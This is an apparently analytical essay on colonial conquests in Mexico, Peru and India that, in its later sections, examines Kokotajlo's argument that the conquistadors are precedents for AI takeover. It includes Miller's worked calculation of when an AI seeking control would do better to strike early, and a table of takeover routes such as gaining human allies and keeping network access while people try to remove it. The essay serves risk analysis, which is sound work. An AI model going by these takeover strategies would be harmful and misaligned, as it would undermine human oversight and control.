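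Similarly, in 1638 Rajasinha II, king of Kandy in the highlands of Ceylon, brought in the Dutch to help him expel the Portuguese. The Dutch took Colombo in 1656 and kept it. Rajasinha turned on them and held the interior, but he could not take the ports they supplied by sea.

Tlaxcala never attempted anything like this. One reason may be that in August 1521 its leaders did not think the Spaniards had become the dominant power. Restall argues that the Spanish conquest of Mexico only began then. The Aztec empire had broken up, and Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco were the powers best placed to take over the region. He dates the end of the conquest to 1547. On this view, Spanish power grew over a generation, so the allies never faced a single moment when they had to choose between revolt and submission.

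Tlaxcala's leaders also had good reason, from the only experience they had, to expect looser rule. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) that a dominant city in central Mexico taxed its subjects but left their politics and religion largely alone. Alliances there had also formed, ruled for a time and given way to new ones. If Tlaxcala's leaders thought the Spaniards would rule like another dominant city, they could plan to deal with them later.

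Killing the Spaniards in Mexico might not have stopped the conquest, because others could replace them. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed more than half his men, but he returned within a year with new arrivals from the Caribbean. He had started with about 500 Spaniards, and about three quarters of the roughly 2,100 who eventually took part in the war came later.

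The allies also distrusted one another. When peoples in western Mexico rose against Spanish rule in 1540, the viceroy marched against them with tens of thousands of native soldiers from central Mexico. Tlaxcala had little reason to expect former Aztec subjects to risk their lives for its independence.

Finally, Tlaxcala had something to lose by revolting. It kept its own government, and its nobles received coats of arms and the right to bear weapons. It was fairly quiet and prosperous for a period after the 1520s. But the historian Charles Gibson found that it still owed heavy labour and tribute despite its exemptions, and conditions there had become much worse by the end of the century. The privileges therefore best explain why Tlaxcala did not revolt in the early decades, when a revolt would also have had the best chance of success.

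Divisions among local people seem to have done the most to protect the Spaniards in Mexico and Peru. Manco had a huge army and a good opportunity, but even some of his own family fought against him. Reinforcements mattered nearly as much, because they gave the Spaniards time to recover from defeats. In Ceylon, supply by sea was probably decisive.

The East India Company's soldiers lost their bargaining power in another way, by helping the Company defeat almost all the rulers who might have hired them instead. Their brokers had always been able to take them to a different ruler, but eventually changing sides was no longer possible. The supply of soldiers now far exceeded the number of jobs, and the Company treated attempts to renegotiate pay or conditions as mutiny. Kolff sees the rising of 1857 as the soldiers' last attempt to recover their old freedom.

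### Did alliances depend on a military edge?

Tlaxcala is the best case for Hoffman's view that European technology attracted local allies. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards in three battles and allied with them only after failing to beat them. In one of these battles, according to HistoryNet, Spanish fire hit the Tlaxcalan ranks hard and drove them back. The Spaniards pursued them, ran into an ambush and had to shoot their way out, with one man dead and fifteen wounded.

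These battles show that the Spaniards had a military advantage, since a few hundred Tlaxcalans or Aztecs could not have survived in their place. But Oudijk and Restall think that Tlaxcala could eventually have defeated the Spaniards if it had kept fighting. Its leaders seem to have decided that destroying the strangers would bring too many losses and that they might be useful against the Aztecs.

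That edge could have been enormous or fairly modest. If a coalition's strength is the sum of its parts, each of the 500 Spaniards in Oudijk and Restall's count would have to be worth 48 native soldiers for the Spaniards to supply half of it. With Hoffman's numbers, each would have to be worth 83. But if 49,000 men face 50,000 and the larger army always wins, 500 newcomers worth three men each could change the result by joining the smaller army.

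This arithmetic leaves out the differences between soldiers. The Spaniards' horsemen and armed boats on the lake did things that additional Tlaxcalans could not have done, however many there were. The Spaniards relied on their allies for food, guides and knowledge of local politics, which they could not have supplied themselves.

Europeans could also attract allies with trade rather than weapons. In Angola, after his European methods failed in 1618, the governor hired the Imbangala, roaming bands of African soldiers who lived by raiding. With their help he sacked the capital of Ndongo, which the Portuguese had failed to do in decades of campaigns. The Imbangala were dangerous even without Portuguese guns. They wanted plunder and a market for their captives, which Portuguese merchants on the coast provided by buying slaves.

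Money was the main attraction in India too. A soldier could join the Company for its pay without believing its troops were better than those of other rulers. Newcomers must have something to offer local collaborators, but it may be silver or access to a market.

Head counts may still understate what Europeans in India contributed to the fighting. Robert Johnson, in a chapter on the Company's recruits published alongside Kolff's, describes a disagreement about this. Philip Mason argued that the British gained the means to conquer India once they learned the value of trained Indian soldiers. Channa Wickremesekera replies that in the main battles of the Seven Years War, European troops invariably led the assaults, while Indian troops mostly guarded the baggage and supply lines. If Wickremesekera is right, the European minority in the Company's army did much more of the decisive fighting in those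 years than its share of the troops suggests.

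## India, 1740–1820: when European-led armies began to win on land

Historians on every side of the debate cite the East India Company's conquest of India. The Company fielded drilled infantry, recruited Indian soldiers, collected heavy taxes, borrowed large sums and faced divided enemies at the same time. India is also where European-led armies first repeatedly beat large Asian armies far from the sea.

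By about 1740, Mughal authority had broken up following the death of the emperor Aurangzeb in 1707. Provincial governors called nawabs ruled Bengal, Awadh and the Carnatic almost as kings, and military commanders had founded states elsewhere. In *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, the economic historian Tirthankar Roy (2010) describes the result as a market for protection. Strong armies from poor regions, above all the Marathas, demanded tribute from rich but weaker states, whose rulers paid one army to keep the others away. The East India Company later began to sell protection too.

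The second change was war between Britain and France, which spread to India in the 1740s. According to the National Army Museum, the Company's armies had been little more than warehouse guards until then. European forces in India had also recently been defeated at Bassein and Colachel.

### Two French victories near Madras

In September 1746 the French captured Madras from the British, and the nawab of the Carnatic sent his son Mahfuz Khan with 10,000 men to take it from the French. On 2 November about 400 of the garrison marched out with two light field guns hidden behind their line. When the nawab's cavalry came close, the line opened and the guns fired. History of War's *Battle of Madras, 2 November 1746* says that the guns struck down seventy horsemen and panic spread to the whole army.

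In most accounts, the French guns fired fifteen shots a minute and the nawab's fired four an hour. Fifteen a minute is hard to believe for muzzle-loading guns, but even at two a minute, each French gun would have fired thirty times as fast as one of the nawab's.

Two days later Mahfuz Khan tried to stop a French relief force of about 250 Europeans and 700 sepoys (Indian soldiers with European training) at the Adyar river. British accounts date the battle to 24 October because Britain still used the Julian calendar. According to History of War's *Battle of St. Thome, 4 November 1746*, the French attacked across the river, fired one volley and charged with bayonets, and the nawab's army broke.

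A single volley from 950 men could not have destroyed an army of 10,000, but the survivors ran. Wibulsilp (2019) explains in *Nawabi Karnatak* that Mughal-style armies were collections of warbands. Each band followed the man who paid it, and tended to leave the field if he died or changed sides. The sepoys received regular pay and obeyed whoever held the rank above them, so they could keep fighting after losing a commander. Irregular horsemen risked their livelihoods as well as their lives when they charged cannon because, as Tirthankar Roy notes, they usually owned their horses and bore the loss if the animals died.

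The flintlocks and bayonets were also newer than the weapons of earlier European expeditions. This helps explain why the Company, which had begged Aurangzeb's pardon in 1690, could win on land two generations later. Kaushik Roy's *The Oxford Companion to Modern Warfare in India* (2009) likewise begins in the 1740s, when a European army first beat an Indian prince's cavalry army.

### Plassey and Buxar

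Siraj ud-Daula, the nawab of Bengal, captured Calcutta from the Company in 1756. Robert Clive retook it and then joined a plot to overthrow the nawab. Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's senior commanders, wanted the throne. The Jagat Seths, the greatest bankers in Bengal, thought their wealth was unsafe under Siraj and backed the plot.

At Plassey on 23 June 1757, Clive had 900 Europeans and 2,100 sepoys against about 50,000 men, according to HistoryNet. But many of those men served under Mir Jafar and held back. Weapons and Warfare's *La Bataille de Wandiwash 1760* puts the number who fought at about 12,000, which makes the odds four to one rather than seventeen to one. The Company's army had only about twenty men killed. Mir Jafar became nawab, paid Clive and his colleagues vast sums, and gave the Company the revenue of twenty-four districts around Calcutta.

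The Indian historian K. M. Panikkar called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". That seems mostly right, although Clive's men had to hold their ground against four times their number. The plotters would probably not have bargained with an army they expected to flee.

Tirthankar Roy doubts that such bargains can explain the Company's rise as a whole. Indian rulers were familiar with intrigue too, since ancient Indian manuals of statecraft recommended it as a weapon. Bankers also lent to all the Indian states, and he argues that their support was more a result of a ruler's strength than a cause of it.

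Buxar is much better evidence of a military advantage. Mir Kasim, who replaced Mir Jafar as nawab, tried to recover control of Bengal but was defeated and fled to Awadh. He returned with its nawab, Shuja ud-Daula, and the Mughal emperor. In October 1764 their army of about 40,000 met the Company's 1,000 Europeans and 6,000 sepoys under Hector Munro. This time the Company had to fight for its victory, losing more than 800 men killed and wounded, over a tenth of its force. Shuja ud-Daula had European officers of his own, whom he paid 300 to 1,000 rupees a month, but they were too few to turn his warbands into a drilled army. The next year the emperor granted the Company the taxes of Bengal.

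### From land revenue to soldiers and back

Bengal's taxes paid for soldiers. The soldiers conquered neighbouring rulers or frightened them into paying for protection, and the new income paid for more soldiers. Other Indian powers tried to do the same, but by Tirthankar Roy's estimates only the Company's revenue kept growing through decades of war. The table compares it with the revenue of the Peshwa, the minister at Poona who was the nominal head of the Marathas:

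| | About 1764 | 1800 | 1818 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue in India | £3 million | £8 million | £13 million |
| Peshwa's revenue | £4 million | £4 million | £1.6 million |

The Company's army grew more than eightfold, while revenue grew roughly threefold. *Indian Army*, an encyclopedia article, gives figures for the Company's three regional armies that add up to 18,230 men in 1763 and 154,500 in 1805.

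Infantry were cheap enough for extra revenue to make a great difference. A Maratha foot soldier earned about 8 rupees a month in 1800, or just under £10 a year, so £1 million would pay about 100,000 of them for a year. Officers, guns, food and transport cost much more. In 1796–97 military spending took 81 percent of the revenue of the Company's three provinces.

The Company covered the shortfall with loans. Its debt in India rose from 1.2 times its annual revenue in 1793 to more than three times in 1809. It raised 90 percent of its war finance in India, even though interest rates there were about twice those in England. The Peshwa borrowed too, but in the 1760s his debt payments took about a third of his net income. In the years for which Roy gives figures, the Company's debt payments never took so large a share, and they fell from nearly 20 percent of revenue to 12 percent in the decade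 of the last Maratha war.

Part of the Company's advantage was luck. Bengal's wet, fertile plains yielded £52 of revenue per square mile in 1795, against £33 in the Peshwa's lands in 1800 and £14 in what remained of Mysore in 1799. A small, rich territory was also cheaper to govern and police. But the nawabs had ruled the same land without becoming the strongest power in India, so fertility alone cannot explain the Company's advantage.

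Roy argues that the Company changed the position of the *zamindars*, the landlords who collected taxes from the peasants. The nawabs might send armed men to a landlord who fell behind, but they rarely removed him. The Company gave landlords a property right that they could sell, borrow against and defend in its courts, but it auctioned their land if they did not pay their taxes. The Permanent Settlement of 1793 made this the rule in Bengal. Bankers and officials bought many of the estates, and landlords with private armies disappeared within a few years.

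Bengal's revenue rose from about £2 million under the last nawabs to more than £5 million some 25 years after the Company took over. Roy attributes the whole increase to taking more from the landlords, since the land had not become more productive. Part of his argument does not fit the dates, because revenue had already more than doubled by about 1790, before the Permanent Settlement. Earlier auctions and pressure on landlords must have produced much of the increase. A severe famine in 1770 delayed the rise by wiping out some of the first gains.

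### Mysore and the Marathas copy the new army

Indian rulers saw what drilled infantry could do and raised their own. Haidar Ali, a general who took control of Mysore in 1761, and his son Tipu Sultan hired French officers and made iron cannon under European supervision. They also used iron-cased rockets, which the British later copied. In 1780 Haidar had about 45,000 regular troops, most of them cavalry, and 40,000 irregulars. Among the Marathas, Mahadji Sindhia, who ruled a large territory in central and northern India, hired the Savoyard officer Benoît de Boigne to raise infantry battalions.

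In January 1779 a Company army of about 3,900 men marched inland from Bombay to put its own candidate in power at Poona. It moved slowly behind thousands of bullocks, while the Marathas burned the crops ahead of it and then surrounded it at Wadgaon. Its commanders agreed to give up everything Bombay had gained since 1773, but their superiors refused to honour the agreement. Like the Portuguese who left their boats in Gujarat, the army could not feed itself in hostile country.

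The defeat at Pollilur, near Madras, was worse. In September 1780 Haidar and Tipu surrounded a detachment of fewer than 4,000 men under William Baillie. Its ammunition carts exploded, Mysore's cavalry broke into its ranks, and nearly all of Baillie's men died or were captured. Munro, the victor of Buxar, was within a few hours' march with a larger force but did not reach Baillie in time.

The Company's wars with these two powers show when the balance shifted:

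| War | Opponent | Main Indian powers helping the Company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1767–69 | Mysore | Hyderabad, which changed sides twice | Haidar reached Madras; each side returned its conquests |
| 1775–82 | Marathas | A rival claimant to the office of Peshwa | The Company returned most of its gains |
| 1780–84 | Mysore | None | Each side returned its conquests |
| 1790–92 | Mysore | Hyderabad and the Marathas | Mysore lost half its territory |
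| 1799 | Mysore | Hyderabad | Tipu died defending his capital; the victors divided much of his land |
| 1803–05 | Sindhia, Nagpur, then Holkar | The Peshwa, Hyderabad and Mysore | The Company took Delhi and large territories |
| 1817–18 | The Peshwa, Nagpur and Holkar | Hyderabad and Mysore | The Company abolished the office of Peshwa |

(Sindhia, Holkar and the rulers of Nagpur were all Maratha powers.)

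The Company won none of its wars against Mysore and the Marathas decisively before 1790, a quarter of a century after Buxar. Still, between 1780 and 1782 it fought both at the same time and survived, which it could not have done without troops and money from Bengal.

Historians disagree about how completely Indian rulers adopted the new methods. Wibulsilp writes that European-style infantry had replaced the warband as the main military model by 1800. Stewart Gordon, in *The limited adoption of European-style military forces by eighteenth century rulers*, finds that few rulers had adopted the full system by then, and that some still had only cavalry. The strongest powers went furthest, but even they usually combined new battalions with old cavalry. Tirthankar Roy's work suggests that adoption was limited partly because rulers who had given their commanders land and taxes in return for service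 could not easily take them back to pay a standing army.

### Tactics, money, officers and allies

Better tactics explain Adyar and Buxar well but the later wars less well. RUSI's *The Anglo-Maratha Campaigns and the Contest for India*, a review by Emrys Chew, summarises the historian Randolf Cooper's findings on the campaigns of 1803. Maratha artillery was deadly, and Maratha sepoys were often better soldiers than the Company's. At Assaye, Arthur Wellesley, the future Duke of Wellington, won with bayonet and cavalry charges rather than superior firepower. He lost about 1,600 men from an army of fewer than 10,000.

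*Bullocks Grain and Good Madeira*, a later history of the same war, instead credits it with establishing the supremacy of the Company's Indian army over its rivals' regular troops. Both views can be true, because an army can win every major battle by a narrow margin. The Company's advantage had limits. In 1805 its troops attacked the fortress of Bharatpur four times without success.

Cooper thinks that espionage, bribery and arranged defections decided the war. The Marathas' new army made this easier because it used the same drill as the Company's, so officers and units could change sides. When war began, the Company offered to pay British officers who left Maratha service, and many did. Pierre Perron, the French commander of Sindhia's infantry, whom Sindhia had never fully trusted, also gave himself up within weeks. The British general Gerard Lake admitted after the battle of Laswari that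 the result would have been very doubtful if French officers had still commanded his opponents.

The defections mattered, but they do not explain why the Company was the better employer. Hoffman argues that it could raise money at a lower political cost, which in his tournament model makes a ruler spend more and win more often. In his account, the Company could use Bengal's taxes to hire away the best officers and their troops. This explains the bribery well, but Hoffman relies partly on Tirthankar Roy's work, so the two do not support the claim independently.

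Administration probably helped the Company turn its money into an effective army. *Empire and gunpowder*, a study of military industry in India, attributes the Company's advantage to an efficient bureaucracy and standardised manufacturing. Kaushik Roy (2011), in *The hybrid military establishment of the East India Company in South Asia*, argues that the Company combined British institutions and techniques with Indian soldiers, animals and supplies, rather than simply importing a European army. This combination would explain how it overcame the problem that had ruined the march to Wadgaon.

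Divisions among the Company's opponents seem at least as important as its money. Mysore fought the Company to a draw in the war that ended in 1784, but lost half its land in 1792, when Hyderabad and the Marathas joined the Company. In 1802 the Peshwa asked for British help after Holkar drove him from Poona. Holkar stayed out of the war in 1803 while the Company defeated Sindhia and Nagpur, then fought the Company alone in 1804.

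Maratha finances may strengthen this point. Estimates from the time put the combined revenue of the Maratha states at £12 million in 1792 and £16 million in 1800. Roy considers these figures greatly exaggerated. If they are even half right, the Maratha states together had about as much revenue as the Company in 1800, but they never spent it on a common war.

The Company's war record fits an explanation based on money and alliances better than one based on tactics. The Company fought in much the same way during its failures around 1780 and its victories after 1790, but over that time its income grew and it gained allies. Tactics mattered most at the start, because the Company would not have had Bengal's taxes without its victory at Buxar.

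### Victories without industrial weapons

These dates are a problem for revisionists who deny that Europeans had general military superiority before industrialisation. Britain had begun to industrialise by 1799, but its soldiers in India still used flintlocks, bayonets and bullock-drawn cannon. The Company first used a steamship in war in Burma in 1824, after it had defeated the Marathas. If Roy is right that nine tenths of the war finance came from India, the profits of British factories did not pay for the conquest either.

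But the Company's victories are not clear evidence that Europe had overtaken Asia on land. Most of the Company's soldiers were Indian, and Indian taxes paid them. The Europeans supplied a system of drill and command, a core of their own troops, and a government that could turn land revenue into a permanent army. These gave the Company a real advantage by 1764 and a decisive one by the 1790s, though only against the kinds of states that existed in India at the time.

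Aurangzeb's empire would have been a much harder opponent than the Indian rulers the Company fought after 1757. Roy puts the revenue of the Mughal provinces at £38 million in about 1707, nearly five times what the Company collected in 1800. Much of that money went to nobles who kept their own troops, so the emperor could not have spent it all on one army. Even so, none of the later rulers had resources on that scale.

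## The argument from the conquistadors to AI takeover

After Plassey, the East India Company needed sixty years to become the dominant power in India. Cortés and Pizarro brought down the two largest empires in the Americas much faster, and their speed has interested writers on AI. The best-known argument is in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote for the research group AI Impacts before he led the team behind the forecast *AI 2027*. He compared the two Spaniards with Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured Goa and Malacca for Portugal, and concluded that an AI takeover might need a smaller capability gap than many people assume.

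Kokotajlo was answering a view he attributed to, among others, Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, two AI researchers he respected. On this view, anyone who wants to take over the world needs more power than the rest of the world combined. An AI system that starts in a laboratory with little money would therefore have to outgrow everyone else, which is unlikely if many organisations are improving their AI at the same time. Kokotajlo called one version "The China Argument" in a later review posted with the essay's copy on the forum LessWrong, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. In this version, China is far more capable than any single human and still cannot take over the world, so an AI would supposedly have to be far more capable than any human too.

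### The premises

Kokotajlo's argument has six main premises:

1. Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque each defeated much larger powers with between about 170 and 1,000 Europeans and a tiny share of the region's resources.
2. Their technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so.
3. They were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience of conquest that their opponents lacked.
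4. They won even though they knew little about the places they invaded and fought among themselves.
5. Three such victories within about thirty years, by men from one corner of Europe, are unlikely to be luck or individual genius.
6. An AI system could have similar advantages over humans in technology, planning and persuasion.

He infers that a small AI could sometimes take over the world without "god-like" technology such as swarms of self-replicating robots. Better software for drones, hacking, military intelligence and propaganda might be enough.

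Kokotajlo argues that technology was not the whole explanation. He imagines that Cortés gave all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, and credits the difference to Spanish cunning and experience. But the warriors would also have lacked the ships that kept bringing more Spaniards. And Cortés was not always the more cunning, since the ruler of Cempoala tricked him into settling a local quarrel.

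The Spaniards' infighting is also less surprising than it looks. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés with a force larger than Cortés's own. Cortés defeated Narváez and recruited his men, so the quarrel left him with a larger army.

### Humans with AI advisers

In Kokotajlo's scenario, humans fight other humans rather than robots. He suggests that those with AI advisers could win, and that by the end the advisers might be the real rulers, using the people who obey them to suppress the rest.

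Kokotajlo developed this idea in a short talk in June 2020. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A would-be ruler offers a better Schelling point than his rivals, meaning a choice that people settle on because each expects the others to. He doesn't have to defeat everyone at once, because a small force can grow as each victory brings allies for the next battle.

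Historians' work supports this part of his argument best, because local people made up nearly all of the army that took Tenochtitlan. But this also changes what the example shows. Cortés joined one side of a war between local powers, rather than overcoming a thousand times his own numbers, and the Spaniards became dominant over the following decades.

### Did disease do the work?

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, made the main objection in the comments on the essay. He argued that Old World diseases explain the American conquests and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. As evidence, he pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas.

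Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had won without help from epidemics, so disease could not be necessary for this kind of success. He also argued that if tropical disease kept Europeans out of Africa, their failure there did not show that their technology and experience were inadequate. This second reply is only partly right, because African armies also beat the Portuguese in Angola.

Barnett answered that Albuquerque had mostly taken trading ports and that successful military campaigns are common in history. Kokotajlo replied that Malacca was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had.

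They then argued about what happens to a society that loses 90 percent of its people. Kokotajlo assumed that it loses about 90 percent of its power. On that assumption, if the Aztecs began 10,000 times as strong as the Spaniards, they would still have been 1,000 times as strong, and their defeat would be nearly as surprising. Barnett thought that such a society would hardly exist, because its chain of command would collapse. Another reader suggested that this amounted to losing 99.9 percent or more of its power, which would cut the Aztecs' advantage to ten to one or less.

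Barnett broadly accepted this reading. He added that smallpox left many survivors disabled, and that people who did not understand an epidemic might blame one another for it. Kokotajlo granted that these points supported Barnett's case, but said the 90 percent figure was wrong for the years of the conquest. He thought the loss in those years was nearer 50 percent. He compared this with the Black Death, which as far as he knew had not let small bands of foreigners take over European governments.

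Both men were partly right. Smallpox damaged the Aztec leadership, as Barnett's argument requires, but it also killed the leaders and soldiers of Cortés's allies. Disease probably damaged coordination more in Peru, if an epidemic did cause the civil war that divided the Incas. But a ruler's death from any other cause could have started the same war.

Barnett agreed that small groups with modest advantages can take over large areas, but denied that such advantages are often enough by themselves. He added that if disease was the main cause, people who worry about AI should study whether it could create pandemics.

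### The caveat and its withdrawal

Kokotajlo at first qualified his claim, adding that such conquests are possible "In times of chaos & disruption, at least". He later withdrew this caveat, writing that he had read "three giant history books" and that his original claims were correct.

He discussed one of them in detail, William Prescott's history of the two conquests, from the first half of the nineteenth century. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he wrote down his expectations before reading it and scored them afterwards. This was a good guard against hindsight, but the results support him less firmly than the withdrawal suggests. He concluded that without disease Cortés would have had a "definitely >10% and possibly >50%" chance. That range allows for a figure of 20 percent, in which case disease could have made a very large difference.

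One of his reasons was that Cortés had ruled Mexico through the captive emperor Moctezuma for several months before smallpox arrived. Prescott relied heavily on Spanish accounts for this story. Restall has since argued that Moctezuma stayed in control for most of that time and that Cortés largely invented the long captivity. A commenter on the predictions also objected to using such an old book and recommended Restall and Sharman instead.

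### Sails, steel and horses

Other critics thought Kokotajlo had underestimated the technology. One reader attributed Albuquerque's success to Portuguese sailing technology. Local ships sailed with the monsoon, which changes direction twice a year. Triangular lateen sails let the Portuguese sail against the wind, so they could attack when their opponents could not easily move.

Ships certainly mattered, but heavy guns and strong hulls explain the Portuguese advantage in open water better than sails do. Historians disagree about whether sailors in the Indian Ocean already had similar sails before 1498. If they did not, they copied the Portuguese within about twenty years, according to the account Kokotajlo found, and Portuguese ships kept their advantage long after that.

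The military historian Bret Devereaux, in an essay in the series *Collections* (2021), argues that Indigenous American armies were thousands of years behind those of Eurasian farming societies in military technology. Apart from ocean-going ships, the Europeans' decisive advantages were old ones such as horses, steel and disciplined formations. A Roman or Han Chinese army would have had many of the same advantages fifteen centuries earlier if it could have crossed the ocean.

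Kokotajlo replied that he saw no strong conflict. When he called the gap small, he meant that it looks small from a list of equipment, since both sides fought mainly on foot with shields and hand weapons and neither had anything like a machine gun. The results showed that the gap was large in practice. His reply keeps the useful warning that observers can badly misjudge an advantage this way, but it gives up the claim that a small advantage was enough.

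Devereaux may go too far in the other direction when he argues that any one of several advantages would probably have been overwhelming on its own. Tlaxcala could probably have destroyed Cortés's company, and the Mapuche stayed independent for centuries. Kokotajlo added in his talk that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

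A comparison of the three cases shows how much the argument depends on combining them:

| Conqueror | Gap in military technology | Help from epidemics | What he gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés | Large | Yes, but historians disagree how much | The Aztec capital, then central Mexico over about a generation |
| Pizarro | Large | Probably, through the Inca civil war | The Inca capital; resistance lasted until 1572 |
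| Albuquerque | Large at sea, small on land | None | Several ports and tolls on some of the trade |

The conquest of a whole empire with only a small technological advantage and no epidemic would best support Kokotajlo's conclusion, but none of the three achieved this.

### Were the cases cherry-picked?

Kokotajlo denied that he had cherry-picked his examples. He began with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that he would find similar stories from the same period, and found Albuquerque after about twenty minutes of searching. The correct prediction is some evidence in his favor, but he was looking for successful conquerors, so he could not learn from his search how many had failed.

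Kokotajlo also describes the three as conquering "three separate empires", which is wrong for Albuquerque. A passage from John Darwin's *After Tamerlane*, reposted in *Day 33 book excerpt After Tamerlane* (2015), calls India's Malabar coast "the perfect target" because petty rajas ruled it and depended on trade. Kokotajlo lists the Mughals among the powers that Portugal beat, but Babur founded their empire in 1526, eleven years after Albuquerque died. He also says that Albuquerque had completed his plan to control the ocean's strategic ports by 1513. But Albuquerque failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, that year, and Muslim merchants kept carrying spices by that route.

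On failures, Kokotajlo wrote that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes". He later guessed that there were one or two failures for every success. Those failures also test his claim about experience, because several of the leaders were veterans of earlier conquests:

| Leader | Earlier experience | Later attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pánfilo de Narváez | Conquest of Cuba | Florida, 1528, with about 300 men | Four survivors reached Mexico eight years later |
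| Francisco de Montejo | Captain under Cortés | Yucatan, from 1527 | Abandoned by 1535; his family conquered the north in the 1540s |
| Diego de Almagro | Pizarro's partner in Peru | Chile, 1535–37, with about 500 men | Turned back without a conquest |
| Hernando de Soto | Captain under Pizarro | North America, 1539–43, with about 600 men | De Soto and about half his men died; no colony |

These men had much the same weapons as Cortés and Pizarro, and more experience than either had at the start. But they faced no empire whose capital they could seize and whose subjects they could recruit. The Maya of Yucatan, for example, lived in many small states, so no single victory could win the whole region.

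Experience did help in other ways. According to Kokotajlo, Pizarro spoke to Cortés before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick describe reconnaissance missions from Cuba to the mainland before Cortés sailed. Engelsberg Ideas' *The world that Vasco da Gama built* credits decades of exploration along the African coast with enabling the Portuguese to understand the Indian Ocean within ten years. The evidence suggests that experience made the conquerors better at exploiting divisions, but that they still needed those divisions.

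One clear example would establish Kokotajlo's most cautious claim, that small forces can occasionally conquer large regions, so the failures do little to weaken it. They are a much bigger problem for any estimate of how often a small force with an advantage would succeed.

### Competing conquerors

In his early 2024 essay *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, the economist James Miller used the same history to ask when an AI might attempt a takeover. Cortés had rivals, and if he had waited for a larger army, another Spaniard might have taken Mexico first. Miller expects that an AI could face the same pressure from other AIs, and so might act early, while its chances were still poor. Such an AI would be too weak to succeed alone and would need human allies, as Cortés needed Tlaxcala.

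Suppose an AI would have a 20 percent chance of taking control today and a 60 percent chance in a year. If it waits, a rival may act first and leave it nothing. Waiting is better only if the chance of this is below two thirds. At 75 percent, waiting gives the AI just a 15 percent chance overall, so it does better to try now. This assumes that the AI wants control for its own goals and that a failed attempt would leave it little worse off than a rival's victory would.

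The history fits Miller's account reasonably well. The governor of Cuba tried to stop Cortés before he sailed, and sent Narváez after him the next year. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado landed an army in what is now Ecuador, hoping for a share of the Inca empire, and left only after Almagro paid him for his ships and men.

Early attempts that fail may warn the defenders without leading them to unite. In 1517 the Maya at Champotón, on the coast of Yucatan, killed dozens of Spaniards on an earlier expedition from Cuba and fatally wounded its leader. Moctezuma received reports of the strangers on the coast before Cortés landed. The Aztecs and their enemies still did not unite against the Spaniards.

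### Later uses of the analogy

The comparison has become common among people who worry about AI. *Stuxnet, Not Skynet*, a 2023 essay on how AI might disempower humanity, stresses that the conquistadors did nothing "magical" to defeat the Aztecs. The April 2025 LessWrong edition of *AI 2027* links to Kokotajlo's original essay.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay online by January 2026, makes the strongest recent argument from the conquests to AI takeover. It argues that if modest advantages let a small Spanish force defeat the Aztecs, an artificial superintelligence with a much larger advantage could defeat humanity. It also draws a more specific lesson from Pizarro, who captured the Inca emperor and then used the empire's own chain of command. The essay treats the East India Company as a model for systems that people introduce for narrow commercial purposes and that gradually take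 over revenue, law and force.

The comparison with the Company is the better supported of these, because it does not require a sudden victory by a tiny force. The essay's general case has the same weakness as Kokotajlo's, because it cites conquerors who won, from the Normans to the Manchus, and leaves out those who had similar advantages and lost.

Recent scholarship on Indigenous conquistadors raises a deeper objection. Many historians now think it misleading to ask how a few hundred Spaniards defeated whole empires, since the Spaniards did not do so alone and did not control most of the territory until much later. When a commenter raised this point, Kokotajlo replied that the test should be how long the losing side still has a realistic chance to expel the newcomers, not when the newcomers gain full control. He thought the peoples of the Americas had lost that chance too quickly to learn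 Spanish methods and unite.

This is a good reply, but it seems the Spanish could still have been defeated for longer than he suggests. Manco had a real chance of retaking Cuzco in 1536, four years after Pizarro seized Atahualpa, and his forces wiped out several columns of Spanish reinforcements. The rising in western Mexico came nineteen years after Tenochtitlan fell.

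## What each explanation implies about AI capability gaps

Kokotajlo and his critics disagree mostly about why the conquerors won. Each explanation supports a different inference about AI takeover and makes different evidence relevant.

| If this explains European success | AI takeover depends mainly on | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| General military superiority | how far ahead one AI system or group of systems is, and for how long | a lead in many fields that rivals fail to close |
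| Sea power | whether strength in one field brings power in others | AI systems that keep their access to networks while people try to remove them |
| Epidemics | a shock that harms people more than AI systems | a pandemic, war or breakdown that leaves governments unable to respond |
| Local allies | what people choose to give AI systems | powerful organisations handing over decisions they can't easily take back |
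| Deference | what AI systems do once obedience stops paying | worse behaviour when a system has a real chance of success |

### How long could one system stay ahead?

If general military superiority produced the conquests, the danger from AI grows with the size of the capability gap and how long it lasts. The best AI system's lead over other systems matters as well as its lead over humans, because people could use slightly weaker systems to resist it, provided that those systems stayed on their side.

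Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, give a rough measure of how quickly others catch up. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

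The delay seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, compared with an average of four months since January on Epoch AI's general capability index. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a delay of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

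The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months when the test questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so the longer figure is probably more accurate. Japan similarly copied the musket long before its armies could use it well.

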